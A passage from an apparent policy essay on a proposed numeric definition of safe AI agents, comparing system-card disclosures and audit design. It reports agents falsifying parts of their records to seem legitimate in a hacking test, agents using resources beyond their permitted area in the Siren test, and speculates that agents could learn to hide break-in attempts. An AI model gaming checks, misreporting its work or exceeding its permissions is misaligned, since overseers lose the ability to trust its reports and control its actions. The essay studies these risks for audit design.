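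Anthropic also calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", referring readers to a separate risk report. It used the same word in November, when it released Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's card, thezvi tentatively agreed with the rating. But on biological risks, he complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have put the model over the next threshold. The trial definition would require Anthropic to state that score before running the test.

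Some developers already publish absolute rates. In March 2026 VentureBeat compared what three companies disclosed about planted instructions. Anthropic gave attack success rates for different agent settings, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card gave test scores without that breakdown. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet but published no such rates.

In November Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether agents use resources outside their permitted area to finish routine tasks. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in 0.6–1.6%. Even the lowest figure is 600 times the trial limit on attempts, but these results don't show that the products would fail. Exame notes that Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers, ran the models without their usual protections, and wasn't estimating how often this happens in everyday use.

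A system card also covers much that the trial definition leaves out. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on political bias, child safety, responses to people in distress and help with biological weapons. A programming agent that met all four trial limits could still do badly on any of these, so a developer would need both the definition and the system card.

### Would developers just follow the letter of the definition?

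A precise limit gives a company a reason to look for the easiest way to meet it. The trial limits apply per task, so a company could divide each eight-hour task into eight one-hour tasks. It would then report the same number of break-ins over eight times as many tasks, which would cut its rate by seven-eighths without making anyone safer. It could also label its riskiest work "security testing", which the definition excludes.

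Agents may learn to do the same. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents in July soon worked out how to produce the answers to their hacking test but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't, but the agents looked for ways to make their work seem legitimate and falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the researchers examined. If developers trained agents to show no recorded attempts at a break-in, some might learn to keep their attempts out of the record.

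A vague claim is even easier to meet than a written limit, because a company that says only that its agent is "safe" has no need to divide tasks or relabel them. When the limit is written down, outsiders can see the trick and prevent it, in this case by counting break-ins per hour of work as well as per task. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking, and they want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of only confirming results on tests the company selected. An auditor could also keep some tests secret and change them each year.

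A general clause would help with harms nobody had listed. It could suspend the safety claim after any serious harm until the auditor decides whether to add that harm to the list. For example, an agent might rent computers and run up a ruinous bill for a small business without crossing any of the four limits. The clause brings back some of the judgement that the numbers were meant to replace, and a company might dispute whether a harm was serious. But the dispute would be about a known event, and the auditor would have the records.
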